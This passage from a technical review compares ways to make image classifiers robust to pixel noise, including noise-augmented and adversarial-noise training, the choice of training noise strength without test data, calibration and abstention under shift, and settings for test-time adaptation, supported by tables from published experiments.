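n = 15.7/(sm)²

images, if noise does not change the spread of the scores.

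| Shift m | Share of noisy images | Images needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,570 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1,570 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 157,000 |

In the top row, a detector that judges images one at a time has an AUROC of only 76%, but 16 images in each group are usually enough for the test. If either the shift or the share is ten times smaller, the test requires a hundred times as many images.

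A two-sample test does not identify which images are noisy, and with a large enough sample it will detect noise too weak to affect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that a model trained to tell new images from old ones helps people judge whether a change is harmful, by picking out the images that differ most.

### Calibration and abstention

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Noise can worsen calibration because confidence often falls more slowly than accuracy. If noise lowered a model's accuracy from 90% to 45% but its average confidence only from 92% to 70%, the gap between them would grow from 2 to 25 percentage points.

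*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well methods for estimating uncertainty work under dataset shift. Calibration generally got worse as corruptions became more severe. Adjusting a trained network's confidence on clean images was not enough, because the same adjustment may not fit noisy ones. Methods that average the predictions of several models did better. The networks tested are now old, so these effects may differ in size for current encoders.

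Even a poorly calibrated score can be useful if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A selective classifier uses such a ranking to decide whether to answer or abstain. Its coverage is the share of images it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ranking, in which every correct answer comes before every wrong one. If accuracy on all images is A and coverage is c, a perfect ranking gives a selective accuracy of 1 when c ≤ A, and A/c when c is larger.

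Applying this formula to DCBM's accuracy on ImageNet under Gaussian noise shows how much abstaining on half of the images could help a model.

| Severity level | Accuracy on all images | Best possible accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 100% |
| 2 | 45% | 90% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |

At level 5, at least nine in ten answers would be wrong, however good the confidence score. To avoid errors, the model would need a perfect confidence ranking and would still have to abstain on 95% of images.

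A fixed confidence threshold makes a model abstain more often if noise lowers its confidence. Suppose the threshold accepts 90% of clean images, confidence scores are normally distributed, and noise lowers them all by 1.2 standard deviations. Coverage, the share of images accepted, then falls to 53%. Selective accuracy, the accuracy on accepted images, depends on which images remain, so a test should report both.

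Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall from a perfect ranking into several parts. One is uncertainty in the labels, which heavy noise increases by hiding the object. Another is ranking error, which ordinary calibration does little to reduce because rescaling every confidence score in the same way leaves their order unchanged. Distribution shift adds a further loss, for which they recommend training methods that take the shift into account, such as domain adaptation or importance weighting. Both require some knowledge of the new images.

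## How the strength of training noise affects robustness

Adding noise to training images is the simplest way to prepare a network for noisy inputs. Two well-known papers reach different conclusions about whether training on one type of noise helps with others, and they used noise of very different strengths.

### The training objective

A network learns by lowering its average loss L, which for classifiers is usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, write the objective for Gaussian noise as

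minimise E[ L(f(clip(x + δ)), y) ].

The average runs over the labelled images (x, y) and over the noise δ, whose values are independent and have mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

If the noise is weak and we ignore clipping, a Taylor expansion shows what this does. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i, and let Hᵢⱼ be its second derivative with respect to values i and j. These second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, H. Then

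L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δᵢgᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢδⱼHᵢⱼ.

The slope term averages to zero because the noise has mean 0. The product δᵢδⱼ also averages to zero unless i = j, when it averages σ². That leaves

expected loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) × trace of H,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ. Weak noise therefore penalises a loss that curves upwards around the training images, and doubling σ makes the penalty four times as large.

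Because the trace can be negative, minimising this formula directly might lower it without limit. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for weak noise and a squared-error loss, penalising the squared slopes of the network's outputs gives the same solution as training with noise. Training with weak noise therefore makes a network's outputs change more slowly as pixel values change.

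Impulse noise has a different expansion. For a replaced fraction c, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, derive

expected loss ≈ L(x) + c Σ(½ − xᵢ)gᵢ + (c/2) Σ(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²)Hᵢᵢ.

The slope term remains because impulse noise moves values towards mid-grey on average, and it is more simply understood as the effect of this small loss of contrast. Wiemann and colleagues interpret it as a penalty on large slopes, but it can be positive or negative. They also drop terms proportional to c², although they train with c as high as 0.65, where c² is 0.42.

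### Why the expansion fails for strong noise

The expansion uses only the loss's slope and curvature at the clean image, but strong noise moves the image to where the loss may be quite different. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives the correct class a lead of 4, so its loss is log(1 + exp(−4)) = 0.018. Suppose also that noise with σ = 0.1 makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of 1.

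| σ | Expected loss from the expansion | Actual expected loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.003% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 16% |

At σ = 0.4 the expansion accounts for only about a third of the added loss. Most of the rest comes from noisy images that have crossed the class boundary, and how steeply the loss rises there has almost no effect on the curvature at the clean image. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021) describes neglecting higher-order terms as a common limitation of this kind of analysis.

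Clipping adds another error to the expansion. With σ = 0.5, a black value averages about 0.20 after clipping, so the noise no longer has mean 0 and the slope term no longer averages to zero. Determining whether σ = 0.2 or σ = 0.5 is better for training therefore requires an experiment rather than the expansion.

### Training on one distortion or several

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared networks with people in a laboratory. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Most of the experiments had five or six observers, and all 12 experiments together produced 82,880 answers.

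Three networks trained on ordinary images did worse than people on most distortions, including uniform noise, which adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel. Under strong uniform noise, one of them, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every picture.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images, drawing the strength for each image at random from the levels used in testing. They trained some networks on one distortion, others on uniform noise and one other distortion, and two on every distortion except one.

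Networks trained on a single distortion did much better than people on that distortion in every case with human results, which were missing only for salt-and-pepper noise. A network trained on uniform noise was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people. Training on more distortions hardly helped. The two networks trained on all the distortions except one of these noises scored 11 to 14% on the missing one, while a network trained on that noise scored more than 70%.

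Adding uniform noise to another distortion improved some results, but those networks also trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 100, which may account for much of the gain. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distorted images may not be enough to solve the problem, since nobody can train on every possible distortion.

### Fine-tuning with half of each batch noisy

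Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet images and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. They tried several fixed values of σ, and also tried drawing σ for each image from a set. The best fixed value was 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, though they compared the values by accuracy on ImageNet-C itself. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 76%.

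The table shows accuracy on the stored ImageNet-C files, averaged over the five levels.

| Further training | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 42.3% | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| Speckle noise | 46.4% | about 45% | 55% | 58% | 49% |
| Gaussian, the benchmark's five strengths | 49.2% | 45.2% | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
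| Adversarial noise | 51.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 66% | 64% |

In these results, training on one type of noise improved accuracy on the others. Training with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on impulse noise by 33 points, slightly more than it did on Gaussian noise. Speckle training more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise, even though speckle never changes a black pixel and impulse noise often does.

The two ways of choosing σ give almost the same overall accuracy but do well on different corruptions. Training on the benchmark's own strengths was 6 to 9 points better on the three noises, as expected when training matches the test. Training with the single strong noise was better on the other corruptions. It raised accuracy by 11 points on frosted-glass blur, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression, but did not improve it on brightness or contrast and lowered it by about 2 points on fog. This pattern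 fits the earlier explanation that noise training makes a network rely less on fine detail.

### Adversarial noise training

Gaussian noise is only one of many noises that act on each pixel separately. Rusak and colleagues therefore built a method that searches for the most harmful noise of this kind while the classifier learns to resist it. The objective is

min over the classifier, max over the noise distribution, of E[ L(f(clip(x + δ)), y) ],

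with the total length of δ fixed. The training program works as follows:

1. It creates a noise generator, a small network that turns random numbers into noise for one pixel at a time, so neighbouring pixels get independent noise. Its output is Gaussian at the start.
2. It scales the noise so that its length is 135 after clipping, the average for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.
3. It adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss.
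4. It adjusts the classifier to lower that loss on batches that are 50% clean. Another 30% of the images get noise from the current generator and 20% get noise from saved earlier versions.
5. It keeps alternating between steps 3 and 4. Every third of an epoch it brings in a new generator, trained from scratch against the current classifier.

The saved versions keep the classifier from forgetting noises it has already learned to handle. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% instead of 51.1%.

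The researchers measured each classifier's tolerance by increasing the length of a random noise pattern for each test image until the classifier made a mistake. Dividing the median length by the square root of 150,528 (the number of values in an image) gives an RMS error.

| Training | Median length, Gaussian | RMS error | Median length, adversarial noise | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 0.10 | 15.7 | 0.04 |
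| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 0.19 | 31.8 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 0.35 | 95.4 | 0.25 |

Adversarial noise training nearly doubled the tolerance to Gaussian noise compared with ordinary noise training. The new tolerance, an RMS error of 0.35, exceeds the estimated 0.30 for level-5 Gaussian noise after clipping. Accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions rose by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, so most of the benefit is specific to noise.

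A variant correlates the noise at nearby pixels, which makes it look a little like snow. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.4%.

### Why the two papers disagree

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos's team used much stronger noise, and a calculation supports them. Geirhos's team turned its images grey and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding noise. Dividing the noise by 0.3 gives the strength that would be equally large relative to a picture with full contrast. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of w/√3, so before clipping:

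| Noise in Geirhos and colleagues | RMS error | Equivalent at full contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, w = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Uniform, w = 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Uniform, w = 0.9 (strongest) | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 10% (mildest) | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 95% (strongest) | 0.49 | 1.6 |

Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C goes up only to 0.38, so even the mildest salt-and-pepper noise was stronger than that.

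Low contrast may also have let the network learn a shortcut. After the contrast reduction, every clean pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65, while salt-and-pepper noise sets pixels to exactly 0 or 1. A network could learn to ignore those extreme values and classify the image from the remaining pixels. That would work very well on salt-and-pepper noise but be useless against uniform noise, which changes every pixel.

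Pretraining on clean images is another possible reason. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch with Gaussian noise than when they fine-tuned. But training with one noise can improve accuracy on another even without pretraining. Ford and colleagues trained their Inception v3 from scratch with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on impulse noise added in memory rose by 28 points.

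The same result is evidence against the share of clean images being the main reason, since Ford's team added noise to every training image. The two networks that Geirhos's team trained on all distortions but one apparently also saw some ordinary colour pictures, yet they still failed on the missing noise. Noise strength, together with low contrast, is therefore the most likely reason that training on one noise did not help with the other.

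Pretraining and clean images may matter more for a network's accuracy on stored files. When Rusak and colleagues repeated their method on Inception v3 with σ = 0.4, accuracy on the stored Gaussian images rose from 42.0% to 60.8%, while Ford's network had gained less than 4 points. Noise training can therefore work despite JPEG storage.

Weaker average noise in Ford's training probably did not cause that gap. The noise averaged 0.2, the same as the benchmark's five strengths, which worked well on ResNet-50. The remaining differences include pretraining, clean images in each batch and perhaps image size. Neither team varied strength, pretraining and the share of clean images separately, which would show how much each contributes.

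### How many training images need noise

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, varying the share of noisy training images from 0 to 100% and repeating each run ten times. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of all pixels in the test images, a network trained only on clean images classified about 25% correctly. Adding that noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy to about 91%, and a larger share made little difference.

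With Gaussian noise, as the share of noisy training images grew, accuracy on clean images held steady at σ = 0.1 but fell at 0.3 and 0.5. A small share of noisy images therefore gives most of the benefit with little loss of accuracy on clean images. But each network was trained and tested on the same noise at the same strength, so the result does not extend to unexpected noise.

Training on clean images before noisy ones can also improve accuracy. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits without labels, then trained a simple classifier on the network's features. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.4 throughout, accuracy on noisy digits was 64.6%. Training the network for 30 epochs on clean digits and then 20 on noisy ones raised accuracy to 83.1%. This supports Rusak and colleagues' choice to start from a network trained on clean images.

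Lu and colleagues then applied the idea to DINOv2, for cases where no clean images exist. They trained first on images cleaned by a denoising network and then on the noisy originals, using the first model as extra guidance. At σ = 1, this gave 4.8 points more accuracy on ImageNet than training on noisy images from the start.

### Noise training in vision transformers

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on 10,000 images with Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C level 1, 2 or 4. Despite the title, the training images had ordinary noise or blur, not adversarial attacks. The model trained on the strongest noise did best on new noisy images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, even though all the fine-tuning images were noisy.

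Noise training did not help this transformer with blur, whereas Rusak's ResNet-50 gained 8 points on defocus blur. Gao and colleagues' strongest noise had σ = 0.26, about half of Rusak's 0.5, and their fine-tuning set was small. They also tested on only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a small gain.

Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, with one noisy epoch after every five clean ones.

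| Model | Noise in training | Error on clean images | Mean Corruption Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.8% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 25.5% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Impulse | 25.1% | 87.3% |
| Vision transformer | None | 20.1% | 69.5% |
| Vision transformer | Gaussian | 19.5% | 66.1% |
| Vision transformer | Impulse | 20.0% | 67.7% |

These gains are small compared with those of Rusak and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 improved from a mean Corruption Error of 77% to 64% with σ = 0.5. The two sets of scores may not be comparable, because 89.1% is unusually high for an ordinary ResNet-50.

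In Wiemann and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, Gaussian noise lowered the mean Corruption Error of a convolutional network from 52.6% to 47.5%, and impulse noise lowered it to 49.3%. This result weakens their conclusion that convolutional networks such as ResNet benefit more from impulse noise, while transformers benefit more from Gaussian noise.

The CIFAR-100 tests also show a trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. The training method limits how much a noisy batch can change the network, relative to a clean batch. In training with Gaussian noise, raising this limit from 0.4 to 2 times the size of a clean update lowered the mean Corruption Error from 47.5% to 43.5%, but raised the error on clean images from 24.9% to 26.9%. The effect of noise on training therefore depends on this limit as well as on σ.

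### A comparison from snow and rain

Training on the strongest corruption is not always the best preparation for a severe test. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found this for weather rather than noise, using small networks trained to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign. A generative model added snow or rain to clean images at severity 2 or 5, and the networks trained on each clean image together with its altered copy. One method, model-based adversarial training, searches for the version of the weather that is hardest for the classifier.

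Under rain at severity 5, networks trained with this method at severity 2 got 70.2% right, compared with 62.8% for those trained at severity 5. Training with randomly added rain showed the same pattern, with 66.1% at severity 2 and 59.2% at severity 5. Under snow at severity 5, training at severity 5 was better for some of the methods, by 2 to 3 points. The results for rain and snow may differ because the generated rain at severity 5 hid too much of the sign to be useful for training, but Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did not test this.

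## Choosing strengths without seeing the test distribution

Someone who trains a model with noise has to choose its strength, usually before knowing what noise the model will meet. Let A(s, t) be the accuracy of a model trained at strength s on images with noise t, and let Q(t) be how often noise t occurs in use. The best choice is the s that maximises

Σ Q(t) A(s, t),

which is the average accuracy in use. A developer can measure A(s, t) for any noise that a program can generate, but Q is unknown.

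### An invented example

The accuracies below are made up for illustration. Each row is a model trained on Gaussian noise with a single standard deviation, and each column is a test condition.

| Training σ | Clean | Test σ = 0.1 | Test σ = 0.3 | Test σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 70% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 69% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 66% | 58% | 50% |

Different beliefs about the test images lead to different choices:

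| Belief or rule | Training σ = 0.1 | Training σ = 0.3 | Training σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clean and 0.1, equally likely | **73.0%** | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Weights of 45, 45, 5 and 5% | 68.1% | **69.6%** | 67.1% |
| All four equally likely | 48.3% | 59.8% | **61.3%** |
| Worst of the four | 12% | 35% | **50%** |

All four rows use the same accuracies, so measuring those accuracies more precisely would not settle the choice.

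A rough estimate of Q can be enough to choose a training strength. Suppose clean images and images with noise of 0.1 are equally common, and the two stronger noise levels are as common as each other. Training at 0.1 is then best if the stronger levels affect fewer than 4% of images, 0.3 is best from 4% to 35%, and 0.5 is best above that. A developer who expects strong noise in 10 to 30% of images can therefore choose 0.3 without a more exact estimate.

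*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Both require assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, and a developer cannot check those assumptions in advance.

### How knowledge of the test leaks in

Rusak and colleagues used knowledge of ImageNet-C twice to choose σ = 0.5. They drew on the benchmark's noise to select nine candidate values, then identified the best one by its accuracy on the benchmark. Their result therefore shows how well noise training works for someone who can consult the test, which a developer facing unknown noise cannot do. Overfitting to particular images is a smaller concern, because with 50,000 images the standard error of an accuracy is only about 0.2 points.

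Their defence was to bracket the scores of any model trained on noise from the test, and to report accuracy separately on the 12 corruptions that are not noise. The model trained at 0.5 still gained about 5 points on those 12, so the benefit did not come only from seeing the test's noise in training. But they had compared the candidate strengths on the same 12 corruptions, so these results don't show that someone without ImageNet-C would have chosen 0.5, or what strength is best for an unfamiliar noise.

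Their adversarial noise training also relied on this choice, since it fixed the total size of the noise at the level that had worked best for Gaussian noise. They tried increasing the size as the classifier's accuracy rose, but saw no improvement and kept the simpler fixed size. If the increasing size did equally well, it might have been the better option for someone without test images.

### Held-out noise

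A developer using ImageNet-C's held-out speckle noise trains models at several noise strengths, picks the one that does best on speckle noise, and only then tests it on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied held-out corruptions for the other groups: Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

Tuning on speckle noise avoids revealing the type of test noise but still reveals its approximate strength. In ImageNet-C, the RMS error before clipping ranges from 0.08 to 0.31 for speckle noise and from 0.08 to 0.38 for Gaussian noise. A strength that suits one range will probably suit the other, but it may be far too high for a camera whose noise has an RMS error of 0.02. Testing whether the chosen strength still works when the test noise is weaker or stronger requires held-out noise from a different range.

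*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a related approach, setting aside one environment for choosing settings. In some experiments, the degree of shift in that environment was between those of the training and test data. Doing the same for noise would require knowing roughly how strong the test noise is.

Press and colleagues used all four held-out corruptions to tune RDumb, a method that adapts a model to unlabelled test images and regularly resets it to its original state. They made a sequence from each possible order of the four corruptions, all at severity 5, and repeated each sequence until the model had processed 750,000 images.

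| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

RDumb resets the model every 1,000 steps, but any interval from 500 to 2,000 gives accuracy within 0.7 points of that setting. Because accuracy varies so little over this range, the interval is safer to tune on corruptions that differ from those in the test than a setting with a narrow optimum would be. The 1,000-step interval also worked on Continuously Changing Corruptions, whose sequences are ten times as long. At the middle difficulty, RDumb reached 38.9% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for the best earlier method.

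*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model whenever the uncertainty of its predictions moves more than k standard deviations from the recent average, rather than at a fixed interval. This raised accuracy at the middle difficulty from 41.6% to 44.2%. However, Mishra compared values of k on that same benchmark and got 43.5% for k = 2, 44.2% for 2.5 and 42.8% for 3. With k = 3, the gain would have been 1.2 points instead of 2.6. Choosing k on the held-out corruptions, as Press and colleagues did for the interval, would have shown how large the gain is without tuning on the test benchmark.

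### Rules for several training noises

Domain generalisation is the study of how to train on data from several sources, called domains, and do well on a new one. If we treat each type of noise as a domain, the three selection rules that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare work as follows:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back some images with each training noise and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on all of them together. This assumes that the test noise resembles the training noises.
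- **Leave-one-domain-out.** With Gaussian, speckle and uniform noise available, train on two and test on the third, in all three combinations. Choose the setting with the best average, then retrain on all three noises. This assumes that the test noise comes from the same wider family.
- **Oracle selection.** Choose by accuracy on labelled images with the test noise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they limited it to 20 queries per algorithm.

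They trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets, none of which involves pixel noise. The table shows accuracy for plain training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that make the same final classifier the best one in every domain. The third column shows the average without Colored MNIST.

| Selection rule | Plain, all seven datasets | Plain, other six | Plain, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
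|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 69.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When models are selected using test-domain data (oracle selection), IRM beats plain training on Colored MNIST by 11.7 points. The lead disappears when they are selected using validation data from the training domains, so a comparison of methods can depend entirely on whether model selection used test-domain data.

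Leave-one-domain-out is a reasonable choice for someone who has several types of noise and expects a new one. Its average result is poor mostly because of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next. That isn't covariate shift, so the other six datasets are a better guide to noise, and on those it is only 0.8 points behind.

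*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap between ordinary and oracle selection as a measure of possible leakage. It recommends testing on several domains, because it is harder to find a setting that happens to fit all of them. For noise, that means using the same training strength for all noise types and levels in the test.

### A strength taken from the distance between classes

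Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, derive a test strength from the dataset itself:

1. Measure the distance between every two images with different labels. The distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value.
2. Take the smallest of these distances and halve it to get r.
3. Add uniform noise between −r and r to the test images.

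At this strength, noisy versions of two images with different labels cannot overlap, so a classifier could in principle classify them all correctly. Siedel and colleagues therefore regard any loss of accuracy as avoidable. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The noise has an RMS of r/√3 = 0.061, about the same as level-2 Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

The rule needs no knowledge of cameras, but r depends on a single pair of images out of about 1.6 billion. One near-duplicate with a different label would reduce r almost to zero. Siedel and colleagues also measured r on the training and test images together, so it is not quite independent of the test set. Nor is r a real limit on random noise, because in an image with 3,072 values, noise somewhat stronger than r would almost never turn one picture into another.

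They trained networks with uniform noise of different widths. A width of 0.05 means noise between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Training width | Clean | Test width 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.106 (r) | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 76.7% | 59.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.03 | 91.3% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 49.7% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 83.8% | 65.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% | 77.3% |
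| 0.106 (r) | 86.1% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 86.1% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 84.2% | 85.4% |

Training with noise of width r gave no special advantage. A training width of 0.07 worked as well as r even when the test noise had width r, and for test noise of width 0.15 the best training width was 0.106. Siedel and colleagues acknowledge that the class distance did not lead them to the best training noise.

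Training at r has the best average and the best worst case over these five columns, but only because they include 0.15. Without that column, training at 0.07 is best on both measures, averaging 88.9% compared with 87.0% for r.

### Ranges and worst cases

Drawing a new noise strength for each training image avoids committing to a single value, but the developer still has to choose the range and the distribution within it. If σ is drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 0.5, 82% of images get a value above 0.1. If it is drawn log-uniformly, so that 0.01 to 0.02 is as likely as 0.2 to 0.4, only 41% do.

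The same problem affects rules for comparing finished models. *WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark unrelated to the detector of the same name, lists selection by average accuracy across domains and by accuracy on the worst domain. For noise, the worst domain is nearly always the strongest noise in the range. If we added a test at σ = 3 to the invented example, every model would probably score near chance there, and worst-domain accuracy could no longer separate them.

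Regret avoids this difficulty. A model's regret on a test noise is the gap between its accuracy and the best accuracy that any candidate reached on that noise, so a noise on which every candidate fails adds almost no regret. In the invented example, the largest regrets are 38 points for training at 0.1, 15 for 0.3 and 5 for 0.5, so minimizing the largest regret selects 0.5. Without the test at 0.5, they are 25, 1 and 5, which selects 0.3. The choice therefore still depends on the range of test strengths.

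Training can also target the worst case. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested a method that gives more weight to domains with larger errors. With training-domain validation, its average accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for plain training, and most of the gap came from one dataset. The result gives no reason to expect a general gain, though average accuracy is not the fairest test of a method meant to protect the worst domain.

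### Camera specifications

Knowing the camera can greatly narrow the range of plausible noise strengths. Siedel and colleagues recommend testing with an application's own corruptions whenever they are known. For example, a camera may have a read noise of 5 photons. In an area that receives a fifth as much light as white, its noise after gamma correction is about 0.005 when white corresponds to 10,000 photons and about 0.073 when white corresponds to 100. A developer whose camera stays within those limits does not need to train for noise of 0.5, though doing so may help with other corruptions.

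A camera's specification can give the sensor's full-well capacity and read noise, but not how dark the scenes will be or how software will process the images. Photographing a plain grey card at each ISO setting measures the noise in the finished image. This may underestimate the noise in real scenes, because denoising software can smooth a plain card more easily than a textured scene.

### Estimating noise from unlabelled images

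If the camera is already in use, its pictures can supply the missing strengths. Suppose N pixel values contain nothing but independent Gaussian noise. The variance calculated from them has a relative standard error of about

√(2/N).

With 200 values the error is 10%, and with 20,000 it is 1%. A single photograph has more than enough pixels.

The difficulty is that photographs also contain texture. One common remedy is to compare neighbouring pixels, since most of the scene cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Half the average squared difference equals

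σ²(1 − k) + v(1 − ρ),

where v is the variance of the clean image, ρ is the correlation between neighbouring clean values, and k is the correlation between their noise. With v = 0.05 and ρ = 0.97, as in the earlier example of batch normalisation, texture adds 0.0015 to the estimated variance.

| True σ | Estimate if noise is independent | Estimate if k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
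| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 0.18 | 0.184 | 0.106 |

Texture more than doubles the estimate for weak noise but barely changes it for strong noise. Correlated noise, which is normal in finished photographs, lowers the estimate. The value of 0.047 is nearly right only because these two errors cancel. Using more pixels would reduce the random error but not these biases.

With a fixed camera, a better method is to compare two pictures of a scene in which nothing moves. The pictures differ only in their noise, so half the average squared difference between them estimates σ² without any contribution from texture. Correlation between neighbouring pixels does not bias the estimate, because the method compares each pixel with itself.

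Repeating the estimate over many images gives an approximate Q. If 35% of 1,000 randomly chosen images have strong noise, the standard error of that share is about 1.5 percentage points, which is often precise enough to choose a row in a table like the invented one. The estimate describes the period when the camera took the pictures, so a summer sample may be a poor guide to winter evenings.

### Calibration sets of rising intensity

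Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, match strengths by a model's confidence instead of by pixel values. Their method calibrates a model for shifted images without labels by adjusting its softmax temperature:

1. Take 5,000 labelled clean images and make five further copies, pixelated at levels 1 to 5.
2. For each of the six sets, find the temperature that calibrates the model best and record the model's average confidence.
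3. Calculate the average confidence on the unlabelled test images.
4. Use the temperature from the set whose average is closest.

A simpler version pools all six sets and needs no test images. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes and on Office-Home, which contains art, clip art, product pictures and photographs.

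| Method | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Temperature from clean images | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| Closest of the six sets | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| All six sets pooled | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | 52.2 | 11.3 |

Choosing the closest set worked very well for sketches, even though pixelation looks nothing like drawing, but it brought no gain on Office-Home. Importance weighting helped on Office-Home but failed on sketches, probably because few photographs resemble them.

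The matching method requires only about 100 unlabelled images, but it assumes that equal confidence means equal accuracy. If a model is 70% confident on both pixelated and noisy images, but right on 60% of the pixelated images and 45% of the noisy ones, the matched temperature will leave it overconfident on noise. A developer could also use matching to choose the noise strength for training, by adding noise to clean images until the model's average confidence equals its average on images from the deployed camera, though Salvador and colleagues did not test this.

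### Choosing settings for test-time adaptation

Methods that adapt a model to unlabelled test images have settings such as the learning rate. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing these settings without test labels. The table gives accuracy on the severity-5 images of ImageNet-C for three of the seven methods tested. TENT changes the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. EATA does the same but skips unreliable and repetitive images. MEMO adapts the model to one image at a time and resets it after each.

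| How the settings were chosen | TENT | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images after adaptation | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| Accuracy on another dataset, CIFAR-100-C | 31.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Most confident predictions | 1.5% | 2.0% | 22.6% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 29.8% | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
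| Accuracy on all test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 25.0% |

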